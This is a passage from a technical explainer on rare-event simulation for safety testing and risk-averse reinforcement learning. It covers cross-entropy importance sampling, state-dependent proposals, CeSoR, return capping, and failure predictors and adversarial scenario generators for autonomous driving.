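5. If the threshold is still below γ, go back to step 2.
6. Otherwise, draw a fresh and usually larger sample from the final proposal. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of samples to estimate the failure probability.

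The fraction ρ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

Suppose x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the system fails when x exceeds 10, which has probability 0.000045. Let the proposals be exponential distributions with other means, and let ρ be 10%. With a very large sample, two facts determine the result of each round. The top tenth of an exponential distribution starts at 2.3 times its mean, and natural values above any threshold exceed it by 1 on average, because the exponential distribution is memoryless.

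In the first round, the threshold is 2.3 and the new mean is 3.3. The top tenth of the next batch starts at 7.6, which gives a mean of 8.6. In the third round, the top tenth would start at 19.8, which is above the real threshold of 10, so the method uses 10 and the mean becomes 11.

| Proposal mean | Samples that fail | Relative variance per sample | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
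| 1 (natural) | 0.0045% | 22,025 | 2.2 million |
| 3.3 | 4.8% | 39 | 3,900 |
| 8.6 | 31% | 13.6 | 1,360 |
| 11 | 40% | 13.3 | 1,330 |

Relative variance is the variance of one weighted sample divided by the square of the failure probability. Nearly all the reduction comes from the first two rounds. Rubinstein's original criterion would have chosen a mean of about 10.5, where the relative variance is 13.29 instead of 13.30, so the simpler calculation adds almost no variance here. The remaining variance is due to the choice of family, because an exponential distribution with mean 11 still puts 60% of its samples below 10. Sampling from an exponential distribution shifted to start at 10 would have reduced the relative variance to zero.

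When a problem has several inputs, the method also shows which ones matter. De Boer and colleagues estimate the probability that the shortest route through a small network is at least 2 units long, when its five links have random lengths with means between 0.1 and 0.4. After five rounds of 1,000 samples, the mean length of the first link in the fitted proposal was almost seven times its original value, while that of the third was only 1.3 times its original value. In Owen's software project, by contrast, the analyst had to know which tasks were on the critical path. A final sample of 100,000 gave a probability of 0.0000134 with a relative error of 3%, and the computation took about three seconds. Plain simulation needed 100 million samples and almost two hours to reach the same precision.

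### What can go wrong in the fit

The score S has to distinguish degrees of danger, so that a near miss scores higher than an uneventful trip. If S only records whether there was a crash, every sample in a batch without crashes gets the same score, so all of them count as the worst and the fit returns the natural distribution. Because it needs these gradations, the method has the same trouble with sudden hazards as multilevel splitting.

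A small batch can also permanently remove a condition. Suppose one of the inputs is whether the road has black ice, and by chance none of the worst samples in a round includes it. The fitted probability of ice is then zero, and no later round can draw it. Smoothing reduces this risk by moving only part of the way to the new fit:

new parameters = α · (fitted parameters) + (1 − α) · (old parameters)

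De Boer and colleagues introduce smoothing for optimisation problems and found that values of α between 0.4 and 0.9 worked best. But smoothing only delays the loss if the bad luck continues. With α = 0.8, five such rounds in a row cut the probability of ice to 0.03% of its original value. A fixed minimum for each probability, or a defensive mixture, protects against this more reliably.

A smaller ρ reaches the failures in fewer rounds but leaves fewer samples for fitting the proposal. The importance weights reduce the effective sample size further. In the exponential example with 1,000 samples per round, the second round keeps 100 samples, with an effective sample size of about 51. That is plenty to estimate a single mean but far too few to fit a proposal with hundreds of parameters.

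### The same name for a policy optimiser

In reinforcement learning, "the cross-entropy method" often means a different algorithm, which searches for a good policy. It draws many candidate settings of the policy's parameters, runs each one, keeps the best few and refits the sampling distribution to them, all without changing the environment. The loop is almost the same as the one for hazards, but it doesn't use importance weights. De Boer and colleagues explain that the starting distribution in an optimisation problem is arbitrary, so the samples don't need to be corrected back to it. For a failure probability, the starting distribution is p, and the value being estimated depends on it.

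In one example, the optimiser searches for a hidden string of ten binary digits, using only the number of correct digits in each guess. At the start, each digit has a probability of one half of being 1. After three rounds of 50 guesses, all ten probabilities have settled at 0 or 1, and the optimiser generates only the correct string.

That collapse is desirable in optimisation but would undermine a search for hazards. Without the weights and the fixed threshold of 10, the mean in the exponential example would grow by a factor of 3.3 every round, from 1 to 3.3, 10.9 and 36. The samples would become more extreme and soon bear little resemblance to the failures that are likely to happen. CeSoR, which trains a risk-averse agent, uses the weighted version to choose the agent's training conditions.

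### A test on a simulated highway

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system. They simulated six vehicles, including the car under test, on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California to estimate how often that car gets into danger in ordinary traffic. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during the episode, calculated from the vehicles' current positions and speeds.

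The natural distribution covered each vehicle's starting position, angle and speed, as well as how the surrounding drivers behave. O'Kelly and colleagues learned the driver behavior from recorded highway traffic. They trained several neural networks to imitate the recorded drivers, then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the networks' last layer. Each draw from this distribution gives a slightly different style of driving. The proposal could therefore make the other drivers behave more dangerously as well as start their cars in more dangerous positions.

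With over 400 random inputs, the importance weights could easily have become unstable, so O'Kelly and colleagues kept the proposal close to the natural distribution. They let the mean of each network parameter shift by at most 0.01 and kept its spread fixed. These limits also kept the simulated drivers' behavior reasonably human.

The first car tested used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The table gives this car's estimated number of dangerous episodes per million at four time-to-collision thresholds, with standard errors.

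| Method | 0.14 s | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.3 million episodes | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 81 ± 8 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain, 100,000 episodes | 20 ± 14 | 100 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 episodes | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The method helps at the two rarest thresholds and makes little or no difference at the others. But the 100,000 episodes don't include the 100 rounds of 5,000 episodes used to find the proposal. If all 600,000 episodes had gone into plain simulation, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.6 instead of 8.9. For this car, the search is worthwhile only if engineers then draw many more samples from the proposal or want the dangerous episodes themselves.

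The second car steered from camera images, which made each simulation about 15 times slower. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the first car and needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 episodes to find a proposal. It produced up to 18 times as many dangerous episodes as plain simulation. At the rarest threshold, another 50,000 episodes from the proposal gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 per million, compared with 113 ± 46 from 50,000 plain episodes. The smaller error easily justifies the 20,000 episodes used to find the proposal.

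The second set of estimates is less clearly right. The cross-entropy estimate was lower than the plain one at all four thresholds, and at one of them it was 190 ± 31 compared with 432 ± 90. All four estimates come from the same episodes, so this is weaker evidence than four separate comparisons would be, and there was no very large plain run to check them against. There was one for the lidar car, and it showed that the cross-entropy estimate at 0.19 seconds was about 2.5 standard errors too low. This pattern could arise if the method missed some kinds of failure, or if the sample happened not to include a few episodes with large weights.

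The method made dangerous episodes 2 to 20 times as common for the two cars, but made failures almost 9,000 times as common in the exponential example. Much of this difference is probably due to the limits on the proposal, which kept the weights manageable but also stopped the proposal from moving far towards the failures.

Under the fitted proposal, other vehicles boxed the test car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. There were also many sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car. A car's centre is closer to its sides than to its ends, so a sideswipe scores as more dangerous than a rear-end crash. The choice of score therefore affects which hazards the search finds.

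### Why one distribution fails over long episodes

O'Kelly and colleagues drew all their random inputs at the start of the episode. When disturbances instead arrive at every step, the most dangerous one usually depends on what has already happened, and a distribution that isn't conditioned on the current state can't account for that.

Suppose an agent receives ten random pushes, each equally likely to go left or right, and falls over only if all ten go the same way, which has a 1 in 512 chance. The cross-entropy method then fits a proposal that gives each push its own probability but ignores the earlier pushes. Half of the natural failures go left and half go right, so the fitted probability of a push to the right is one half at every step. The closest proposal in this family is therefore the natural distribution, which makes falls no more likely. If random variation tips the fit to one side,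 the simulator will produce many falls, but only in one direction, and the estimated chance of falling will tend to be half the true value.

A proposal that depends on the state solves the problem. It draws the first push at random and then repeats it, so every episode ends in a fall. Every episode also has the same weight, (1/2)¹⁰ divided by 1/2, or 1/512, so a single episode gives the exact probability of a fall.

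The general rule uses V(s), the chance of failure from state s under natural disturbances. If each disturbance x determines the next state s′, the best proposal is

q*(x | s) = p(x | s) · V(s′) / V(s)

After three pushes to the right, for example, the chance of a fall is 1/128. Another push to the right raises it to 1/64, so its probability doubles from one half to 1, while a push to the left makes a fall impossible and gets probability zero. The weight of each step is V(s)/V(s′), and along a trajectory that ends in failure these ratios cancel:

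V(s₀)/V(s₁) · V(s₁)/V(s₂) · … · V(s_{T−1})/1 = V(s₀)

Every failure therefore has a weight equal to the failure probability, however long the episode is. But V is unknown, so a practical method has to learn V or learn the proposal directly.

### Learning a proposal that depends on the state

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* introduces accelerated policy evaluation (APE), a method that learns V. APE treats the environment's randomness as an adversary's policy. After every step, it updates V with a weighted temporal-difference rule like REASA's, then shifts the adversary's probabilities using the formula above. The paper proves that APE converges when there are few enough states to store a value for each. For larger problems, APE estimates V with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between observed points, and uses a neural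 network to represent the proposal, which can have several modes.

The hardest test was a left turn across the path of another car, with a crash probability of 1.7 in a million. APE started from a somewhat widened distribution so that some crashes would occur, and it took about 1,000 episodes to reach a 75% crash rate. Plain simulation would take about 1.8 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one crash. The adversary learned to accelerate early in the episode and then drive normally. The operator didn't have to know in advance which steps were worth changing, because training had identified them.

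APE produced crashes often, but its estimates varied widely. Over five runs they averaged 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so a single run gives at best a rough idea of the true value. The paper also reports results for a version of the cross-entropy method that divided states and disturbances into a coarse grid. On both versions of the left turn, this version produced crashes even more often than APE, but its estimates were close to zero. The paper suggests that it had concentrated on a few kinds of crash.

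Corso and colleagues learn the proposal directly and stay closer to the original cross-entropy method, keeping its rising threshold and weighted fit. But their proposal is a neural network that takes the current state as input. No simple formula gives the best fit for such a network, so they improve it by gradient steps. Each step makes the disturbances in a failing trajectory more likely, in proportion to the trajectory's weight. The update closely resembles a policy gradient in which the environment is the agent and the weighted failure is its return.

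They tested this on a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright for 20 steps while random torques push it. The pendulum falls in about two of every 100,000 episodes. The table gives the average error in the estimated failure probability after 50,000 episodes, as a share of the true value. Some versions split the sampling among two or four proposals.

| Method | Discrete torques, one proposal | Discrete torques, four proposals | Continuous torques, one proposal | Continuous torques, two proposals |
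|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 99% | – | 103% | – |
| Cross-entropy, ignores the state | 51% | 52% | 52% | 25% |
| Gradient version, uses the state | 22% | 11% | 51% | 10% |

Letting the proposal depend on the state more than halved the error with discrete torques, but made no difference with continuous torques and one proposal. The pendulum can fall either way, but the proposal for continuous torques was a normal distribution, which has a single peak and so can't favour pushes to the left and to the right at the same time. Its estimates were about half the true value, as in the example with ten pushes. Adding a second proposal let each specialise in one direction, and the error fell to 10%.

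Physicists have arrived at a similar method for studying improbable paths of particles. In *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020) explain that rewarding an adversary for reaching the rare event isn't enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning tends towards a policy that always does the same thing. It would produce only the trajectories with the highest reward, whereas a sampler has to produce every relevant trajectory in the right proportion. They show that a Kullback–Leibler penalty for departing from the natural dynamics achieves this. As Corso and colleagues point out, their method assumes that the sampler can choose the next state freely, which few driving or robotics simulators allow.

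*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* also makes the proposal depend on the state. It is uncertain how far the approach scales. The pendulum has three state variables and a single torque. In Corso and colleagues' first trials, both algorithms failed when each disturbance had many dimensions. O'Kelly and colleagues handled hundreds of dimensions, but they drew them only once per episode and let the proposal move only slightly.

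## How is cross-entropy sampling used to train a risk-averse agent?

O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to test finished driving systems. In CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), Greenberg and colleagues use it to find dangerous contexts while an agent is still learning. The agent learns to maximise CVaR, its average return over the worst fraction α of episodes.

### The CVaR policy gradient

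CeSoR builds on a gradient for CVaR that Tamar and colleagues published in 2015. The learner runs a batch of N episodes with returns R₁, …, R_N and finds the threshold v, the return that marks off the worst fraction α of the batch. It then estimates the gradient as

(1/(αN)) · Σ wᵢ · 1[Rᵢ ≤ v] · (Rᵢ − v) · ∇log π(τᵢ)

The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions in episode i, summed over the episode's steps. The importance weight wᵢ is 1 if the batch comes from the natural distribution. The update ignores every episode above the threshold. In the worst episodes, which remain, Rᵢ − v is never positive, so the update makes the agent's actions there less likely. With α = 1% and a batch of 400, the update uses only four episodes.

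The threshold also limits which algorithms can be used. Ordinary policy-gradient methods reduce noise by subtracting a learned estimate of the state's value from the return. Tamar and colleagues showed that subtracting anything except the threshold biases the CVaR gradient and can reverse its direction.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues use a maze to illustrate a more serious problem. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a number of points drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. The average loss to the guard is only 6.4 points per trip, so the short path has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of trips along it, the guard takes about 76 points on average. An agent optimizing for those trips should take a longer path that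 avoids the guard.

An agent trained with the CVaR gradient never learns to take the long path. At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reach the target by the short path and 10% by the long one. The agent soon learns to avoid the guard, and the share of long-path episodes rises to as much as half of the batch. But none of these episodes is among the worst 5%, so the gradient never reinforces them. After about ten updates, the worst 5% in most batches are all episodes in which the agent met no guard and didn't reach the target, each with a return of exactly −32. The threshold v is then also −32, so Rᵢ − v is zero and the gradient vanishes.

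Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. Their Theorem 1 applies when a fraction β of the current policy's episodes, larger than α, all have the same lowest return. The probability that the threshold rises above this return in any of the next n updates is then at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For α = 5%, β = 25% and batches of 400 episodes, this bound is less than one in ten million even over a million updates. Larger batches reduce it further because they are less likely to contain unusually few bad episodes. Starting from a policy trained for average return doesn't help in the maze either, since that policy already prefers the short path.

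### What better sampling could gain

The other problem, wasted episodes, would disappear if the simulator could produce only the worst fraction α. Each such episode would be 1/α times as likely as under the natural distribution, so its importance weight would be α. The expected gradient would stay the same, and Proposition 1 in the CeSoR paper shows that

variance under tail sampling ≤ α · variance under natural sampling

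At α = 1%, the learner would need at most a hundredth of the episodes for the same precision.

No real sampler achieves all of this gain. The result assumes that the learner knows the exact threshold and that the simulator can draw complete episodes from the tail. In practice, a simulator can draw only contexts, and a bad context doesn't guarantee a bad return, because the return also depends on the agent's actions and any uncontrolled randomness. The family of distributions the operator chooses may also fit the dangerous contexts poorly.

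### The algorithm

CeSoR addresses blindness and waste separately. To avoid blindness, it starts with the ordinary average-return objective and gradually becomes more risk-averse, which Greenberg and colleagues call soft risk. To reduce waste, it uses the cross-entropy method to draw dangerous contexts more often. With the settings from most of the experiments, each update works as follows:

1. Draw 80 contexts from the natural distribution p and 320 from the current proposal q, and run the policy once in each.
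2. Give each natural context a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of p/q.
3. Use the 80 natural episodes to estimate the return that marks the worst fraction α.
4. Refit the proposal to the contexts with the lowest returns, counting each by its weight. Use every episode below the threshold from step 3, or the worst 20% of the batch if that is more.
5. Lower the current risk level α′ and update the policy with the CVaR gradient at that level, using the same weights.

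The fourth step is the weighted fit with a moving threshold from the previous section, except that the target now depends on the policy. The natural episodes keep the agent exposed to every kind of context in case different ones become dangerous.

At update m out of M, the risk level is

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(0.8M))

In the maze, with 250 updates and α = 5%, the risk level falls to 52.5% by update 100 and to 5% by update 200. EPOpt also started by training on all runs. Greenberg and colleagues describe their schedule as heuristic and don't claim it is the best.

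"Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" proves that CeSoR converges to a stable point of the CVaR objective, which may not be the best policy. The proof assumes continuous returns, so it doesn't cover the exactly tied returns that make the gradient vanish in the maze. It also uses the full importance weights, whereas the experiments clip them to between 1/5 and 5.

### Results in the maze

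The table gives the returns of the trained agents in the maze. Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only its average.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for average return | 4 | −63 |
| Distributional method for average return | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional method for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
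| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR learned the long path, which scores two points lower on average than the ordinary policy gradient but avoids the very bad trips. It needed both the cross-entropy sampler and soft risk. Without soft risk, the agent overlooked the long path, as it did under the plain CVaR gradient. Without the sampler, it learned the short path, and by the time the risk level was low enough to discourage the short path, it had stopped trying the long one.

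### Where does the extra caution come from?

Greenberg and colleagues explain the second ablation by saying that soft risk lets the agent see successful strategies, while the sampler keeps it risk-averse by testing those strategies in bad conditions. This explanation is incomplete, because correct importance weights cancel the effect of oversampling on the expected gradient. At any given risk level, the sampler should only make the gradient less noisy. Less noise could explain the result if it lets the agent recognise the danger of the short path before it abandons the long one.

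Some of CeSoR's caution may also come from clipping, which biases the weights. Suppose the sampler raises the guard's probability to 80% and the mean payment to 80. An episode with a guard and a payment of 150 should have a weight of about 0.04, but the lower limit raises this to 0.2, so the episode counts five times as much as it should. Over the whole batch, the weighted average payment is about twice its true value of 6.4. The long path loses only about 8 more points to steps, so even a learner that maximises average return would favour it under these weights. A run without clipping would help to show how much of the caution comes from this bias.

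Clipping weights above 5 introduces bias because it shrinks the weights of ordinary contexts. Defensive-mixture weights would have given the same upper limit without this bias. CeSoR already draws a fifth of its contexts from p, so it would only have to divide p by 0.2p + 0.8q instead of q.

### Driving and server allocation

In the driving game, the agent follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds, staying close without colliding, and sees the leader's position 0.7 seconds late. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks a random action, which is hard braking with probability 0.002. The sampler can change the probabilities of all five of the leader's actions, with no prior information about which are dangerous. It learned to sample lane changes and hard braking more often.

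With α = 1%, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its agent kept a safer distance, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with the ordinary policy gradient. The plain CVaR gradient had a worse CVaR than even the ordinary policy gradient.

The third task is to rent servers for a website. New servers take two minutes to start, and about once in 72 one-hour episodes, a sudden peak doubles the rate of requests. CeSoR's agent usually ran five servers and added more during a peak, while the plain CVaR agent ran eight all the time. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower than the plain CVaR agent's. Compared with the ordinary policy gradient, its CVaR cost was 44% lower and its average cost was 7% higher.

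This task was difficult for the sampler. Ideally, most training episodes would contain exactly one peak, but the operator had let the sampler adjust only the chance of a peak in each second. Raising that chance enough to make one peak likely also produces episodes with several. Half of each batch came from the natural distribution here, instead of a fifth. When Greenberg and colleagues refitted the proposal to the worst 30% of episodes instead of the worst 20%, the sampler failed to make training more dangerous. They note that an operator could easily spot this failure from the returns.

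In both tasks, removing either soft risk or the sampler worsened the mean and the CVaR, which adds to the evidence from the maze that the two work better together. However, the confidence intervals on the paper's learning curves reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs, so it's hard to tell how much the results depend on a lucky run.

These hazards are also much more common than the ones that make plain simulation impractical. The guard appears in 20% of episodes, hard braking in about 4%, and a peak in about 1.4%, so a natural batch of 400 would contain about 80, 16 and 6 such episodes. If a hazard occurred once in a million episodes, CeSoR's first batches would almost certainly contain none, and the sampler would need near misses to guide it.

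The threshold is also a weak point at low risk levels. In the driving game, CeSoR estimates the worst 1% from 80 natural episodes, so the threshold is the worst return among them. An α of one in 10,000 would need a far larger natural sample or a weighted estimate.

Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the operator must control at least part of the environment's randomness and choose a suitable family of distributions. CeSoR also works only with policy-gradient methods.

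### From dangerous episodes to dangerous tasks

In 2023, Greenberg and colleagues followed up CeSoR with RoML, which applies the sampler to meta-learning, in which an agent learns to adapt quickly to tasks it can't identify in advance, such as walking with an unknown body mass. The aim is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction α of tasks rather than of episodes.

This change removes the bias that Tamar and colleagues found. Updating a policy changes how likely the worst trajectories are, but it can't change how often a heavy body occurs. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the gradient therefore stays unbiased with any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, which allows more advanced training algorithms.

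RoML uses importance weights to refit the task distribution but not to update the policy. If the sampler produced exactly the worst fraction α of tasks, the unweighted average return would be the CVaR, so the policy update would need no weights. When the fit is poor, the agent trains for whatever mixture of tasks the sampler produces. As in the pendulum test, a proposal with a single peak can't cover two extremes, such as very light and very heavy bodies.

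They added RoML to two existing meta-learning algorithms and tested it on simulated running and walking robots, with 30 training runs per experiment and α = 5%. It raised the CVaR in all 18 experiments and the average return in five. The CVaR rose from 1,072 to 1,259 for a running robot with varying mass, but only from 1,140 to 1,141 in another experiment. A simpler version that discarded all but the worst tasks failed to learn in any of the running experiments, possibly because so little of each batch remained. RoML did much worse when a naive search for bad tasks replaced the cross-entropy method.

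Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR as a comparison, which did worse than the unmodified meta-learning algorithms. Its CVaR was 902 for the robot with varying mass. But CeSoR wasn't designed to adapt to hidden tasks, so these results are little evidence of how well it works on the problems it was meant for.

### Alternatives that leave the simulator alone

More recent work looks for ways to use the discarded episodes without controlling the environment. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but replace any return above a cap C with C. For a policy with return R,

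E[min(R, C)] ≤ α · CVaR + (1 − α) · C

If C equals the α-threshold of the CVaR-optimal policy, that policy maximises the right-hand side, so maximising the capped average also maximises CVaR. This threshold isn't known in advance, so the algorithm keeps adjusting the cap towards the current policy's threshold. The agent can now learn from episodes with mediocre returns, although it still can't distinguish between two returns above the cap.

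Mead and colleagues object that soft risk can leave an agent stuck with the policy that is best on average if the risk-averse policy is very different. They made the guarded maze harder by penalizing every step, up to 161. An agent that wanders without finding the target now does worse than one that takes the short path, so a risk-averse learner has more reason to settle for that path. Return capping learned the long path in all six runs. The plain CVaR gradient never learned to reach the target, and a stronger version found the long path in two of six runs.

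The method was sensitive to the lowest cap it allowed. In the maze, starting at the theoretically correct cap worked worse than starting lower, because the agent settled on the short path before finding the long one.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all the return quantiles below α. Luo and Delage train a network on every episode to predict these quantiles and add the resulting gradient to the usual CVaR gradient. In another version of the maze, with ten runs per method, their agents quickly learned to avoid the risky square, while agents trained with return capping didn't do so in every run. Their method also reached the highest CVaR in a lunar-landing task. They leave open whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

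Neither comparison included CeSoR, so its performance against these newer methods remains unknown. Luo and Delage left it out because it requires control of the environment's randomness. Both papers suggest combining their methods with CeSoR's sampling, which makes sense because capping and quantile gradients use the episodes in a batch more efficiently but don't make hazards appear in it.

Researchers have also used soft risk without the cross-entropy sampler. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) use a similar schedule to train language models to avoid toxic text, taking their prompts from a fixed dataset. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a CVaR objective for fine-tuning.

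## How can the sampler keep up as the agent's failures change?

CeSoR refits its proposal after every batch because the agent keeps changing. Once the sampler learns where the agent fails, the agent improves there and the proposal becomes outdated.

Suppose other vehicles cut in front of a car from the left in 1% of natural episodes and from the right in another 1%. Early in training the car handles cut-ins from the left badly, so the sampler makes them common and makes cut-ins from the right very rare. The car learns to keep to the right of its lane. If the sampler doesn't adapt, it uses most of the simulation on cut-ins that the car can already handle.

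Keeping right has also made the car worse at cut-ins from the right, which the proposal seldom draws. If it draws them in 0.1% of episodes, each one has an importance weight of 10, and their contribution to the gradient has about ten times the variance it would have under natural sampling. Once the sampler finds these failures and switches sides, the car may move to the left of its lane, and the cycle starts again. Long training on one hazard can also spoil the car's response to another, because a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation.

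If the importance weights are exact, an outdated proposal that still covers every condition makes estimates noisier but does not bias them. However, the driving methods described below train without these weights, so their samplers also change what the agent learns to do.

### How fast must the sampler adapt?

For the cross-entropy method to work with a changing agent, Greenberg and colleagues require the policy to learn more slowly than the sampler adapts. The dangerous contexts then hardly change while the sampler searches for them, and an existing proof shows that the sampler converges to the available proposal closest to the target. In a test with no agent and a fixed target, their sampler needed only two rounds of 1,000 samples to match the average of the worst 10% of outcomes.

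In the cut-in example, a slow policy moves only slightly to the right before the sampler switches sides, so the car swings a little around the middle of its lane. A fast policy goes all the way across each time.

CeSoR updates the sampler and the policy once per batch, so whether the condition holds depends on how far each update moves them. An operator can lower the policy's learning rate or refit the proposal several times between policy updates, but both usually require more simulation. However, a very responsive sampler also follows the random variation in each batch.

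The sampler can also stop oversampling a hazard once the agent avoids it. After CeSoR's agent had learned the long path in the guarded maze, the guard no longer affected the return, and the sampler gradually drifted back to the natural distribution. This did no harm because learning was almost finished. If the agent had later stopped avoiding the guard, new failures would have had to occur before the sampler oversampled the hazard again, and that could take a long time when the hazard is rare.

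### What natural samples can catch

CeSoR draws 80 episodes per batch from the natural distribution, so it has some chance of sampling a new failure region that the proposal misses. If the region has natural probability r, the probability that at least one of the 80 episodes falls in it is 1 − (1 − r)⁸⁰.

| Natural probability of the new failure region | Batches that contain it | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
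| 0.01 | 55% | 2 batches |
| 0.001 | 7.7% | 13 batches |
| 0.0001 | 0.8% | 125 batches |
| 0.00001 | 0.08% | 1,250 batches |

The driving game had 500 updates, so a region of probability 0.0001 would turn up in about four natural episodes during training. A region ten times rarer would have a one-in-three chance of turning up at all. A single such episode strongly affects the refitted proposal, because it has a weight of 1 and most of the oversampled hazards have smaller weights. But natural samples alone protect only against fairly common new failures. To find rarer ones, the sampler has to infer where they are from failures it has already sampled.

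### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, inferred the failures of a finished agent from those of its earlier versions. In one simulated task, a car had to drive around a randomly shaped track without hitting a wall, and in the other, a humanoid robot had to stay standing from a random initial pose. After roughly 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes. The cross-entropy method would have had little information to guide its sampling, because there was no score for near misses.

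Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and their falls were already in the training records. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on this data to predict the probability of failure. Its inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions, if the training algorithm used any. They left out data from the very beginning of training, when the agents failed all the time.

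To search for a failure, they drew starting conditions from the natural distribution, 1,000 for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid. They ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, then repeated this with fresh draws until the agent failed. For each task, the table gives the median number of episodes needed across five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Search method | Car | Humanoid |
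|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Starts that caused failures in training | – | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

The median saving was a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. Including the 70 minutes spent training the humanoid's predictor, the search was still 61 times faster than random testing.

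Replaying old failures was less reliable. For one humanoid agent, none of the starting conditions that had caused a fall in training caused one again, although the agent still fell from others. Retesting old failures is useful for detecting forgetting, but an agent can pass all of those tests and still be unsafe.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate failure probabilities. If f(x) is the chance of failure from start x, the best proposal is

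q*(x) ∝ p(x)√f(x)

The square root appears because the outcome is still random once the start is fixed, so the proposal uses the outcome's root-mean-square size, as it did for gradients. To get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time, this method needed 750 episodes for the car and 15,000 for the humanoid, while plain simulation needed 11,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every common way of failing. They also suggest that the predictor didn't miss any large group of failures.

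The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related places. In the ideal case, the chance of failure is g(x) · h, where g(x) is how dangerous the start x is and h is how failure-prone the agent is. If an earlier agent fails 100 times as often, its data contain 100 times as many failures for learning g. The predictor can get h badly wrong without harm, because that error multiplies every prediction by the same constant, which changes neither the ranking of the starts nor the proposal.

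If the final agent instead fails in a new way, g has changed and the predictor directs the search to the wrong places. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running plain simulation alongside as a safeguard, which takes at most twice as much computation as plain simulation alone. For the humanoid, they also used a type of network that predicts a higher risk for starts unlike any in its data.

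The tests covered only finished agents, and the assumption may hold less well for an agent that trains on the failures the predictor finds. Such training removes the failures the predictor can detect, so those that remain are more likely to be of other kinds. Even in ordinary training, later versions of an agent weren't consistently safer among 50 saved versions of a humanoid agent, and the last was not a reliable choice.

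### Refitting the predictor during training

A predictor can stay current if it gets new data as the agent learns. *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents CLIC, a method that does this with a library of simulated highway scenarios. In each round, CLIC runs the current policy on a random sample from the library and trains a network to predict which scenarios end in an accident. It then draws training scenarios in proportion to predicted accident probability. The random sample can reveal new failures, much like CeSoR's natural episodes, and the weighted draw still includes some easy scenarios.

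Over five runs, CLIC had a higher average success rate than training on random scenarios, only on recent failures, or on an equal mix of the two. Training only on failures fixed many of the scenarios that the policy had originally failed, but the policy began to fail some that it could handle before training. Niu and colleagues tested on the same library they used for training, so the results show better retention of known scenarios but not better handling of new ones.

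CLIC's predictor still describes the policy as it was at the last test. AlignADV, the method Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) present in *From Attacks to Curricula*, instead gives its predictor information about the current policy. It records which actions the policy chooses in a fixed set of driving states, some typical and some close to a collision. Like Paul and colleagues, Mei, Nie and colleagues call this summary a fingerprint. The predictor combines the fingerprint with the actions the current policy would take in states recorded from earlier runs of a scenario to estimate the chance of success without a new simulation. But those recorded states may no longer be relevant if the current policy would take the car somewhere else.

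AlignADV also avoids a problem with samplers that select only for crashes. As the agent improves, more of its remaining crashes may be unavoidable, and it learns little from those. Mei and colleagues run each generated scenario with a rule-based driver that knows how the other vehicles will move, and train the scenario generator to prefer scenarios this driver can survive. The whole framework needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baselines, a saving that reflects both better scenarios and better predictions.

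### Training an adversary alongside the agent

CLIC can only choose from scenarios already in its library. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) instead trains the generator itself, in a method called ADV-0. The generator controls the path y of another vehicle and acts as an adversary. With J(y) for the current policy's return against that path, and p(y) for the path's probability under a model of ordinary traffic, its target is

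q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ)

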